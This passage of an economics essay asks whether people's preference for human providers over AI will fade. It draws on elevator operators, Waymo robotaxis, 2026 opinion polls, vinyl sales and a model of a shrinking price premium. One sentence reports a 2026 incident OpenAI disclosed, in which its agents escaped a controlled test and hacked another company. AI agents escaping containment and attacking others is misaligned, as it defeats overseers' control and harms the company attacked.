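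Today's young adults didn't grow up with AI. Someone who is 29 now was about 25 when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a child who was six then won't turn 18 until 2034. It is too early to say how people who learned to read with an AI tutor will feel about leaving decisions to AI.

If objections fade, people may be resigned to delegation rather than happy with it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver who took part in the poll that the Los Angeles Times describes, expects self-driving trucks to take his job. He said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Resignation like his could be hard to distinguish from acceptance in a survey.

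### Elevators and robotaxis

People have lost their attachment to human operators before. Push-button elevators that passengers could run themselves existed by about 1900, but large buildings kept paying operators for another half-century, partly because many passengers were afraid to ride without one. In September 1945, about 15,000 elevator operators and other building workers in New York went on strike and stopped much of the city's office work, which gave landlords a strong reason to do without operators. In 1950, the manufacturer Otis installed a fully automatic system in an office tower in Dallas, and the industry reassured passengers with emergency telephones, stop buttons and recorded voices. The economist James Bessen later examined about 270 occupations listed in the 1950 US census and found that elevator operator was the only one that had disappeared mainly because of automation.

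Fear and technical limits both delayed the switch to push-button elevators. Early ones worked poorly in tall buildings, where several cars had to share the traffic, so operators were useful until better controls arrived. Once the elevators worked well, the preference for an operator faded within a couple of decades.

Robotaxis are spreading faster. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. It gave 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and more than 400,000 by February 2026. Some riders pay extra to avoid a driver. In San Francisco in spring 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that the average Waymo ride cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. These riders chose Waymo, and some were probably paying for the novelty or a cleaner car.

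The wider public has been slower to accept self-driving vehicles. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of drivers afraid of riding in one rose from 54% in 2021 to 68% in 2023, then fell to 61% in 2025. Most of them had never ridden in one. The market can therefore grow quickly among people who like these vehicles while most others still fear them.

Neither example involves much loss of personal control, since an elevator passenger still chooses the floor and a taxi passenger was never driving. Both are good precedents for people who want a human operator because they doubt the machine. They are weaker precedents for a saver who wants to make her own choices, or for the man who wants a person to be accountable for his pension ruling.

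### Why people might come to want humans more

So far, Americans have grown warier of AI while using it more. According to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026), the share who used AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026, while the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. In the same poll, 81% preferred having medical scans read by both a human and AI to having them read by AI alone, even when told that AI could read them better than humans. Some may have thought the combination would be more accurate still. Britons are also worried about AI, yet YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* finds that half of them use it every week.

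The Bentley-Gallup survey that Semafor describes suggests that attitudes toward AI don't always soften over time. Americans' views of AI improved for two years, but then the share who saw more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year.

Most of the measured rise came before the AI incidents of 2026, such as the one OpenAI disclosed that summer, in which its agents escaped a controlled test and hacked another company. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported the 11-point increase in March. When Quinnipiac repeated the question in September, 53% expected more harm than good, which *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) calls "little changed." After the incidents, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 39% of respondents in September thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August (*Three in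 four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, The Straits Times). With 1,277 respondents, an increase that small could easily be chance.

The incidents may have changed opinions that these questions don't measure. Someone can find AI harmless in her own life and still worry about what it might do to the world. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that this worry rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Fear of AI also isn't always a wish for human control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

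*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten American adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. This was a single poll, so it can't show whether support is growing. But even a brief backlash could have lasting effects if voters get laws passed before it fades. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

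Some companies already advertise that they use people. The soap and cosmetics brand Dove promised in 2024 never to use AI to create or alter images of women in its ads. In late 2025, the American radio company iHeartMedia adopted the slogan "guaranteed human" and said it wouldn't use AI-generated presenters. Both evidently expect customers to care, though their promises don't show how much customers will pay. iHeartMedia still encouraged its staff to use AI for jobs such as scheduling and audience analysis, so its promise of human voices didn't extend to the decisions behind them.

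People could also value human contact more as it becomes rarer. Someone who speaks to five shop assistants a day may be glad to avoid a sixth, but if machines handle all her errands, she might look forward to a chat with her pharmacist. One respondent to the poll reported by the Los Angeles Times worried that overusing AI could "create a lack of personal connections." Imas's experiments suggest that scarcity raises the value of human-made things, although they didn't test conversation.

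Vinyl records show that people can return to something they had almost abandoned. American sales fell to about a million a year in the mid-2000s, then climbed to more than 40 million in 2024, long after streaming had made recorded music nearly free. Many of the buyers were born after CDs had replaced vinyl. But vinyl brought in only about 8% of the recorded-music industry's revenue in 2024, and most of its buyers also stream music.

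### What a fading premium changes

How much it matters whether preferences fade depends on what is happening to costs. Suppose buyers will pay a premium of 100% for a human, so they accept up to twice the AI's price. If the premium shrinks at a continuous rate d while the ratio of the human price to the AI price grows at rate g from 1, they keep the human until:

e^(gt) = 1 + e^(−dt)

With g at 10% a year and no fading, this gives the same 6.9 years as in Case 1. If the premium fades by 5% a year, they keep the human for about 5.6 years. Fading ends human provision only about 16 months earlier, because the machine's growing price advantage would have ended it soon anyway.

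Suppose the human always costs 50% more than the AI, and buyers are initially willing to pay 100% more. If that premium stayed fixed, they would keep choosing the human. If it shrank by 5% a year, it would fall below 50% after about 14 years, and they would switch to the AI.

| Yearly fading of a 100% premium | Price ratio grows 10% a year | Human always costs 50% more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 years | Forever |
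| 2% | 6.3 years | 35 years |
| 5% | 5.6 years | 14 years |
| 10% | 4.8 years | 6.9 years |

Fading therefore matters most where the cost of choosing a human has a limit, which is also where human control otherwise looks safest. In Case 2, the man who valued a human ruling at $120 would always pay $100 for one if that value stayed the same. If it fades by 5% a year, he stops paying after about three years and eight months.

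Nobody has measured such a rate, and 5% a year would be fast if only younger generations changed. Suppose people are adults for 60 years, so about a sixtieth of adults are replaced each year. Suppose also that today's adults will always pay up to 100% more for a human, but everyone who comes of age from now on will pay only up to 40% more. If humans cost 50% more, only the newcomers choose the AI, and after 14 years they are just 23% of adults. The change could come much sooner if existing adults also got used to machines.

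The preference could also grow. If the 100% premium rose by 5% a year while the price ratio grew by 10%, buyers would keep the human for 9.6 years instead of 6.9. If humans always cost 50% more than the AI, someone whose premium started at 40% and rose by 5% a year would want to switch from the AI to a human after about four and a half years, but could do so only if human providers were still in business. Record buyers could go back to vinyl because a few pressing plants had survived, but a bank that wanted human loan officers again might find that the last experienced ones had retired.
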